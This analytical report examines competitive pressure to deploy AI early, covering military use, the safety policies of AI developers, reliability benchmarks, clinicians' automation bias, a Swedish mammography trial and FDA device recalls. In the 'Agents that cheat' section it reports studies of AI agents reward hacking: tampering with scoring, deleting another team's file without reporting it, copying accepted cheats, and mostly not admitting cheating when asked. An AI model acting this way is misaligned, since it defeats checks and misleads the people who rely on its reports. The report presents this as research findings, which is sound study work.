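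Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found quantitative risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks but not decide which ones to accept. The United States largely kept to this division of labour during a nuclear arms race.

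Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers and some AI safety organisations have instead invoked a race against China, which makes more risk seem acceptable without anyone having to say how much. They expect this to weaken the armed forces it is meant to strengthen, because adversaries can exploit unreliable and insecure systems.

The memo fits this account closely, except that Hegseth, who accepted the extra risk, is a cabinet secretary, not a technologist. That gives the decision more democratic authority than Khlaaf and Myers West feared. But he did not quantify the risk either, so neither Congress nor the public can tell how much the department has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West's case is mainly historical and can't show how far talk of a race has changed any particular decision.

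### What has happened since January

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the first seven months under the memo. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, but the two think many of the barriers the policy removed should have gone long ago.

The department has not moved at the speed it demands. It missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven projects, and by mid-August it had not commented on their status. A single security approval can still take 12 to 18 months, and none of the department decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 reported getting one in under six months. The 30-day deadline therefore reflects what Hegseth wants, but it is poor evidence of how quickly most models reach their users.

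AI is already used in some of the most dangerous work. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, commanders used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the latest public test of Maven, in 2024, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the programme knows how many identifications were correct during the campaign. Outsiders cannot establish what people inside a classified programme know, but the public has no way to find out the number.

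The lack of testing is due to staff losses as well as competition. Hegseth cut the staff of the department's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, eight months before the memo. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A second office, which was building test procedures for AI, lost people to buyouts and to an order to return to the workplace. With so few testers, the department would have struggled to evaluate new models even with much more time.

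Other parts of the government have asked for more testing without providing the means to do it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but it did not assign the work to an office or fund it, and it repeated the one-month deadline. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee, but none of them exists, although the deadlines for all three have passed.

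Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval but protect capability evaluation. Security approval checks whether a program endangers the network it runs on, and they think a provisional approval with continuous monitoring suits models that change every few months. Capability evaluation determines whether the system does what its supplier claims and how it fails. They want independent testers to repeat it for every new version, with human analysts as the benchmark. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a benchmark for military AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Comparing Maven with analysts would still have given commanders useful information, provided that testers also looked at which objects it got wrong.

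### Safeguards that depend on rivals

AI developers face the pressure more directly, and two of the largest address it in their safety policies, which describe how each developer thinks it should respond when a rival takes less care. The policies cover catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and have little to do with errors in drug orders.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions would then achieve less, because the danger would already be in the world. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the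 other AI developer".

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), put this more briefly as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. The conditions in the full text make the clause much narrower than the line suggests, and OpenAI would break its own policy if it used the clause secretly.

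The condition about overall risk is the weakest of the three. OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and a small increase in risk is easy to excuse when somebody else has already caused a large one. If five developers relax their safeguards one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 10%, no single step looks alarming, but together they raise the risk by about 60%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

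Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the policy change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed its policy in anticipation of a race, much like the firms in Choi and colleagues' model that release early because they fear a rival will.

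Anthropic's explanations vary somewhat by audience. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reprinted in PC Gamer). A statement to Business Insider (quoted in Firstpost) cites "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But in the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) hardly mentions rivals. It blames tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. One such safeguard is the highest level of protection against theft by foreign governments, which a RAND report it cites describes as "currently not possible".

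These reasons are compatible, and the one about tests has received too little attention. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It can't show that the risk is high either, because laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the trials finish. A developer in that position might have rewritten its policy even without competitors. But Anthropic says it met its previous level of safeguards at reasonable cost, so the old policy was still workable when the company replaced it.

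Anthropic still has some commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary. The second commitment could help prevent a race driven by fear.

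Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, the situation in which race models predict the most trouble. Anthropic (2026) clarified in a later revision that it may pause in any circumstances, but it has not promised to. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now disregard such promises from AI developers.

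OpenAI's framework has a different problem, which is that a model reached the level it calls Critical before the company had updated the framework. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to make the update first. It was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had become the first to reach the Critical level, for cyberattacks, and still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI did not simply ignore the threshold, since it added stronger safeguards for Astra.

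### What insiders and executives report

In April 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for tests from months to days because of competitive pressure. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a model due out in spring 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) also reports an allegation that OpenAI ran many of its tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released.

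OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety and told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient. Its own announcement partly supports both sides, saying that the company could now improve its models more often and needed automated tests to keep up. This confirms that the release schedule shaped the testing but doesn't show that rivals set the schedule.

The number of days spent on testing is also a crude measure, because software can run thousands of test cases overnight. But people need time to search for unfamiliar kinds of failure, because an automated test finds only what somebody thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, a non-profit that tests models for such abilities, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively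 short time.

Outsiders often can't settle such disputes. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites another Financial Times report, which said that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI reorganised the team, and only the company's internal records would show whether the company now does less testing.

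Surveys suggest that fear of falling behind is common well beyond AI developers. Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives for IBM's 2025 CEO study, and 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology.

IBM sells AI and advice on adopting it, so it benefits if executives worry about being late. The survey question was also about business value, not safety, and an investment may never get beyond a trial. An executive who buys a sales chatbot without knowing whether it will pay off might still insist on a year of tests for a tool that orders drugs. The survey supports the idea that firms buy AI partly because others are buying it, but it can't show that they knowingly take risks with people's lives.

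### Organisations that held back

Firms sometimes resist the pressure to deploy. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 to work on safety and security, and says it lost ground to competitors as a result, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to its computing costs. Only OpenAI knows how much ground it lost, but a pause is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because a company that isn't serious about restraint has little reason to accept the losses.

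OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind everyone. In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's appeals for outside help. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits on capability, though the proposal does not specify those limits. Altman and Brockman also defend competition as a source of progress and a check on the concentration of power. The request makes sense for a firm caught in a race to the bottom, but it would also make sense for a leading firm that wanted to slow down the firms behind it.

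Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War gives some idea of what happens when one supplier refuses. The company insisted on barring its models from fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 1 May it expanded the list of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. In June, the presidential memorandum ordered an end to contracts with companies that impose such limits. The dispute was about which uses to allow rather than how much testing they needed, but it fits Anthropic's argument that a developer acting alone may lose its influence without slowing anyone down.

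A deployer can sometimes stop more easily because nobody else can use the system in its place. In May 2022, Oregon's child welfare agency told its staff that they would stop using an algorithm that, since 2018, had helped them choose which families to investigate. The Associated Press had reported in late April that a similar tool in Pennsylvania had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. The Oregon agency had no competitors that could take over its cases.

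## Experiments on AI reliability and human checking

Researchers have run controlled experiments to test two arguments an organisation can make for deploying AI early: that current models rarely make mistakes, and that a person will check their output anyway.

### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 18 models do things most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 136 questions, each in four versions that differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Each model answered all 544 prompts six times.

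The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues at Google then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% right on single tries but 73.7% on the stricter measure.

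If every answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts, which it gets wrong almost every time. Other models are more erratic. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

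The hospital would need to test for these two kinds of error differently. If the model always misreads one clinic's template, any trial that includes the template will reveal the problem, but if it misreads the template one time in six, a single run will probably not show the error. The hospital could run the model several times on each test note and have software compare the drafts, so a pharmacist would need to check only the notes whose drafts differ.

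Different models also tend to fail on the same prompts. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries at one version of a question about spatial relationships, and 11 wrong answers to the other three versions combined. This is further evidence against treating a second language model as an independent checker.

Reliability also depends on how much reasoning the deployer pays for. When Kelly and colleagues switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%. A hospital that tested the order tool at one setting and later chose a cheaper one would have to test it again.

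The scores probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Misread images also account for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas the hospital's notes are text. On text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. Without calculators or other tools, people got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, even though the researchers had dropped the questions that people found hardest. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 out of 16.

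In 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and either answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. This kind of error could easily occur in prescribing. If a doctor deliberately chose an unusual dose, a drug-order tool might replace it with the usual one. The guard would allow the change because the usual dose is within the limits.

### Agents that cheat

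AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, can also pass a check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

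The scenarios, set in 11 environments, cover agents that tamper with the scoring, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary they should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, without reporting it. At the hospital, the order form might reject any draft without a drug strength, and an agent could get past this check by entering a plausible strength that the doctor never chose.

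The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact rates. The confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data, which means a hospital can't check whether any resemble its own work. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

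Cheating also depends heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If the hospital had several agents working from a shared record, it would need to test them together.

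Cheating can also inflate test scores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to inspect what a model did as well as its final answer.

### From a benchmark to the hospital

None of these tests can give the hospital an error rate for drug orders. Kelly and colleagues asked single questions, without a deployer's instructions or access to other software. The order tool would have long instructions and a connection to the patient's record, either of which could make it more or less reliable. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would rule out only error rates above about one in 180.

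A benchmark score also counts every error equally, whereas the failure profile that Wu and colleagues describe includes the severity of errors. The hospital can use benchmarks to choose which models to try and to reject some early. For example, it shouldn't let a model read photographs of medicine packets if the model regularly misreads text in images. But it has to measure the rate of dangerous drafts on its own notes, and then find out how many of those drafts its staff would catch.

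### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

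The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped, but it clearly did not fully protect them from the effects of flawed advice.

Doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. The second average understates the effect of wrong advice because half of the flawed set was still correct. If doctors were also right 90.5% of the time on the three correct cases, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors who read the wrong advice may have done even worse.

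Some of the mistakes doctors make when using AI might have happened without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study that compared doctors with and without AI assistance. The AI listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information. When the AI was wrong, assisted doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases and unassisted doctors in 40.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

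Most of those mistakes would therefore probably have happened without the AI. This makes the AI look less harmful, but it also makes human checking look less reliable, because it suggests that doctors are least able to catch errors in the cases where the model is most likely to make them.

An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

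Advice was wrong far more often in these experiments than it would be in a product a hospital was likely to buy, so the average harm in practice should be smaller. But each error might be harder to catch, because a doctor could see hundreds of good drafts before a bad one. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had a similar job, watching for rare failures, and was distracted when one occurred.

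People don't necessarily learn to recognise an AI's errors through experience with it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The doctors could have learned from feedback after each treatment that both groups responded equally well, but they struggled to do so when this contradicted the AI.

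### Doctors who ignore good advice

Telling doctors to be more sceptical can make their diagnoses less accurate if the AI is usually right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI's recommendation had differed from the clinician's first answer in only 13 of those 46 cases, so it could have led clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis in at most 1% of assessments.

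When the clinicians rejected a recommendation that differed from their own diagnosis, their final answer was right only 32% of the time, so more scepticism would probably have made them less accurate. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which ignoring the AI was more common and more serious than following it when it was wrong.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reviews a 2024 trial in which doctors gained almost nothing from using a language model that outperformed them. Fifty doctors scored a median of 76% on written cases with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

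One reason may be that people judge machines harshly after seeing them fail. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites an experiment in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even though it predicted much better than people did. The hospital's doctors could therefore trust the order tool too much in its first months, then too little after its first bad mistake.

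### Warnings, explanations and time

A useful warning has to identify which AI outputs are suspect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such warnings with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers put errors into the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of the advice in each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

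The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Planted errors can make an automated checker look more accurate than it is, and these models may have found the inserted errors easier to spot than errors they would have made themselves. The trial is good evidence that doctors respond to accurate warnings, but weaker evidence that a hospital could produce them.

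The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested the same kind of help in several formats with radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases each. They improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning may help because it gives the reader something to check, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

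The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach et al., 2026) found that an AI's suggestions influenced pathology judgements more when participants were short of time. Experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protected them from its errors but might also lead them to ignore good advice.

### When a reviewer is a real safeguard

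Human review can remove most of the errors from a draft. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study of notes made by speech recognition, in which the share with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. These reviewers could compare the text with what the doctor had said. *For the record* adds that omissions are harder to find.

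*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. If a hospital fills the time a tool saves with extra appointments, then even with the same software it loses much of the safeguard, because doctors have less time to check the notes.

A reviewer is a real safeguard if they can check the output against something else, have time to do so, and can reject it without getting into trouble. The hospital's doctors are in a fairly good position because they know which drug they decided to prescribe. Checking a draft against that decision should be easier than diagnosing a stranger from a page of text, as the doctors in Qazi's trial had to. The pharmacist is in a worse position if the only record of the doctor's decision is the draft the doctor signed.

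A reviewer is only a nominal safeguard if the deployer relies on their signature without knowing how many errors they catch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the hospital can't assume its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as those in a published experiment. The signature may also shift the blame to the doctor without making the draft any safer.

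The hospital's earlier calculation assumed that doctors catch nine in ten dangerous drafts. If they catch only six in ten, four times as many get past them. The model could then produce only 250 dangerous drafts a year, rather than 1,000, before the hospital exceeded its limit.

The hospital could measure how often doctors catch errors by planting some among the normal drafts, as long as the software blocks every planted order before the pharmacy can fill it. If doctors caught all of 30 planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that they catch at least nine in ten errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to include omissions and doses that are wrong but plausible, and the doctors should not know when the test is running. The hospital would also need to repeat the test after a few months, when the tool had become routine.

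### The Swedish mammography trial

In breast cancer screening, for example, researchers gathered strong evidence before AI came into wide use. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could safely replace some of the second readings. It enrolled about 106,000 women from April 2021 to December 2022, randomly assigned them to normal screening or screening with AI, and followed them for two years. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

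The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also supported the radiologists' decisions. A person still read every mammogram, so the trial provides no evidence for letting software read them alone.

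The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers that radiologists missed, so if the software made radiologists careless, there should be more of them in the AI group. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, and the rate was 12% lower with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one.

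The trial still met its goal, which was to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. Even the top of the range is below that limit. The researchers chose the limit in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. When interval cancers are included in the total, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. AI did not cause more false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

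AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the benefit of the extra detections is uncertain. Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Some might never have caused harm, which would mean the women were treated unnecessarily. The European position paper considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

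The trial also covered one country, one AI product and a single round of screening. It used version 1.7 of Transpara, and a newer version was available before the final results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of old Norwegian mammograms, found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers. This suggests that the update did not make the model worse, but nobody has shown in a randomised trial how radiologists work with it.

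Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a programme that screened a million women a year without it while waiting for this evidence may have missed the chance to find about 1,400 cancers earlier each year. But nobody could have known this when the trial began, and the women in the trial did not have to wait. A health service could introduce other systems the same way, first as part of a trial.

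### Laboratory tests, simulations and live trials

Wrong AI suggestions badly misled the radiologists reading mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, but radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI than without it. Both results can be true because the trial measured the combined effect of all the AI's advice, most of which was presumably right, rather than the effect of wrong advice alone.

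A laboratory test of the software alone can cover tens of thousands of cases, including rare ones collected on purpose. For the order tool, it would measure the rate of dangerous drafts but not how many of them doctors sign. A simulation with doctors can safely measure how many they catch, but it usually lasts an hour or two, and the participants know they are being watched. It can't show whether they will stay alert for months or lose the skill to work without the AI. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at finding abnormalities unaided after routinely using AI.

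A trial in live service includes these effects if it runs long enough. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's output. But they did not plant errors in that output, so the result can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong suggestion.

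Non-randomised studies of live services can be larger and quicker than randomised trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers routine screening in Germany, where radiologists chose whether to use the AI. They found about 18% more cancers with it, which is consistent with the Swedish result. The German figure would be less convincing on its own, because radiologists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, or may use it on different cases.

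Even a large randomised trial provides little evidence about rare harms. The Swedish trial had 175 interval cancers among its 106,000 women, too few to tell whether AI reduced them. If the hospital switched on the order tool in half of its clinics for a year, it could learn whether ordinary dosing errors became more or less common. But it would almost certainly see no lethal orders in either half, so it would still have to rely on the guard and the planted errors to judge that risk.

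## Studies of AI in hospitals and medical devices

Few medical AI products get a trial like the Swedish one for mammography. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, clears most medical AI products without requiring new tests on patients. Hospitals then decide how much more testing to do. Researchers have used recall notices, trial registers and hospital records to find out how well this system works.

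### The 510(k) route

Most manufacturers of AI devices use the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must share their intended use and main technical characteristics, but the manufacturer usually doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had come through this route. Of the others, 22 had gone through the De Novo process, for devices with no predicate, and two through premarket approval, both of which are more demanding.

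The 510(k) route makes sense for small changes. If a company puts a new screen on a heart monitor that has worked well for years, a trial would reveal little. But each device only has to resemble its predicate, so after several generations a product may have little in common with the first device in the chain, which may not have had a trial either. The rules allow a manufacturer to use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate. AI adds another difficulty, because two programs with the same purpose can fail in different ways. One program that looks for strokes on brain scans might miss small bleeds, while another might perform poorly on images from older scanners.

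Manufacturers often do some clinical testing anyway. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. For 218, the FDA's public documents stated that there had been no such study, and for 180 they didn't mention whether there had been one. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, which usually means that researchers ran the software on old records. Such a study can measure the software's accuracy but not how doctors respond to it. Only 12 were randomised trials, and another 41 were prospective. The documents did not give the design of the remaining 259.

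### Recalls of AI devices

If too little testing lets faulty devices onto the market, untested devices would probably be recalled more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked up 950 cleared AI devices in the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. The total is so high because they counted each recall notice once for every device it covered, so a notice covering five devices counted as five recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls.

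About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This is partly because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. But the first year still seems to be the riskiest. Lee and colleagues estimated the risk of a first recall with a method that allows for the devices' newness, and it was about 3.4% in the first year, roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years, and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

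Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds are the chance of a recall divided by the chance of no recall. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of those without it would be.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 903 devices in Windecker's data. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% for those with one, and 7.2% where the documents left this unclear. Combining the first and last groups, as Lee and colleagues seem to have done, gives an odds ratio of about 3.1. The raw results of the two studies agree closely, but they are not independent confirmation because both teams studied largely the same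 devices.

The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year as 3.7% with a clinical study (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). These data are consistent with clinical studies having a large benefit or none.

The difference is smaller partly because Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a product included hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance, but not for hardware. If products with hardware are also less likely to have clinical studies, some of the difference Lee's team found may be due to hardware rather than a lack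 of testing.

Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because their model included problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. They also had only 43 recalled devices from which to estimate the effects of some 30 characteristics, and their statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a lack of testing leads to more recalls, but they can't rule out another explanation, that companies that skip clinical studies are also less careful in other ways.

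Recalls are a poor measure of harm. A recall happens only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to the device. If a program overlooks one tumour in 50, the radiologist who relies on it may never find out. A company may also fix its software with an ordinary update, which Lee and colleagues did not count unless the company labelled it a recall. A device without recalls may therefore be safe, or its users may not be reporting its mistakes. Some recalls may also concern faults that harmed nobody.

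The same uncertainty affects Lee's finding that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch faster, which would fit the economic models of early release. But large companies may also have more customers to find faults and more staff to handle complaints.

### Evidence that patients benefit

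A device can avoid recall and still not benefit patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They followed links from the FDA's summary of each device to a trial register and found 34 trials. In 28 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure. Three measured how smoothly the clinic worked, and only three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live normally.

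More than three devices have probably been tested. Summaries written at clearance can't list trials that began later, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not count trials that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome. Windecker's team found 53 prospective studies, including the randomised ones, for a list with 454 fewer devices. But even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of ten relevant trials, only about 2% of the devices would have been tested in one.

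Some devices do not need an outcome trial. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber and doctors already know how to use that measurement, a good study of the software's accuracy may be enough. Software that advises doctors whom to treat needs stronger evidence, because its advice may be accurate but come too late, or doctors may ignore it. Outcome trials are also expensive, and even the Swedish mammography trial did not measure deaths.

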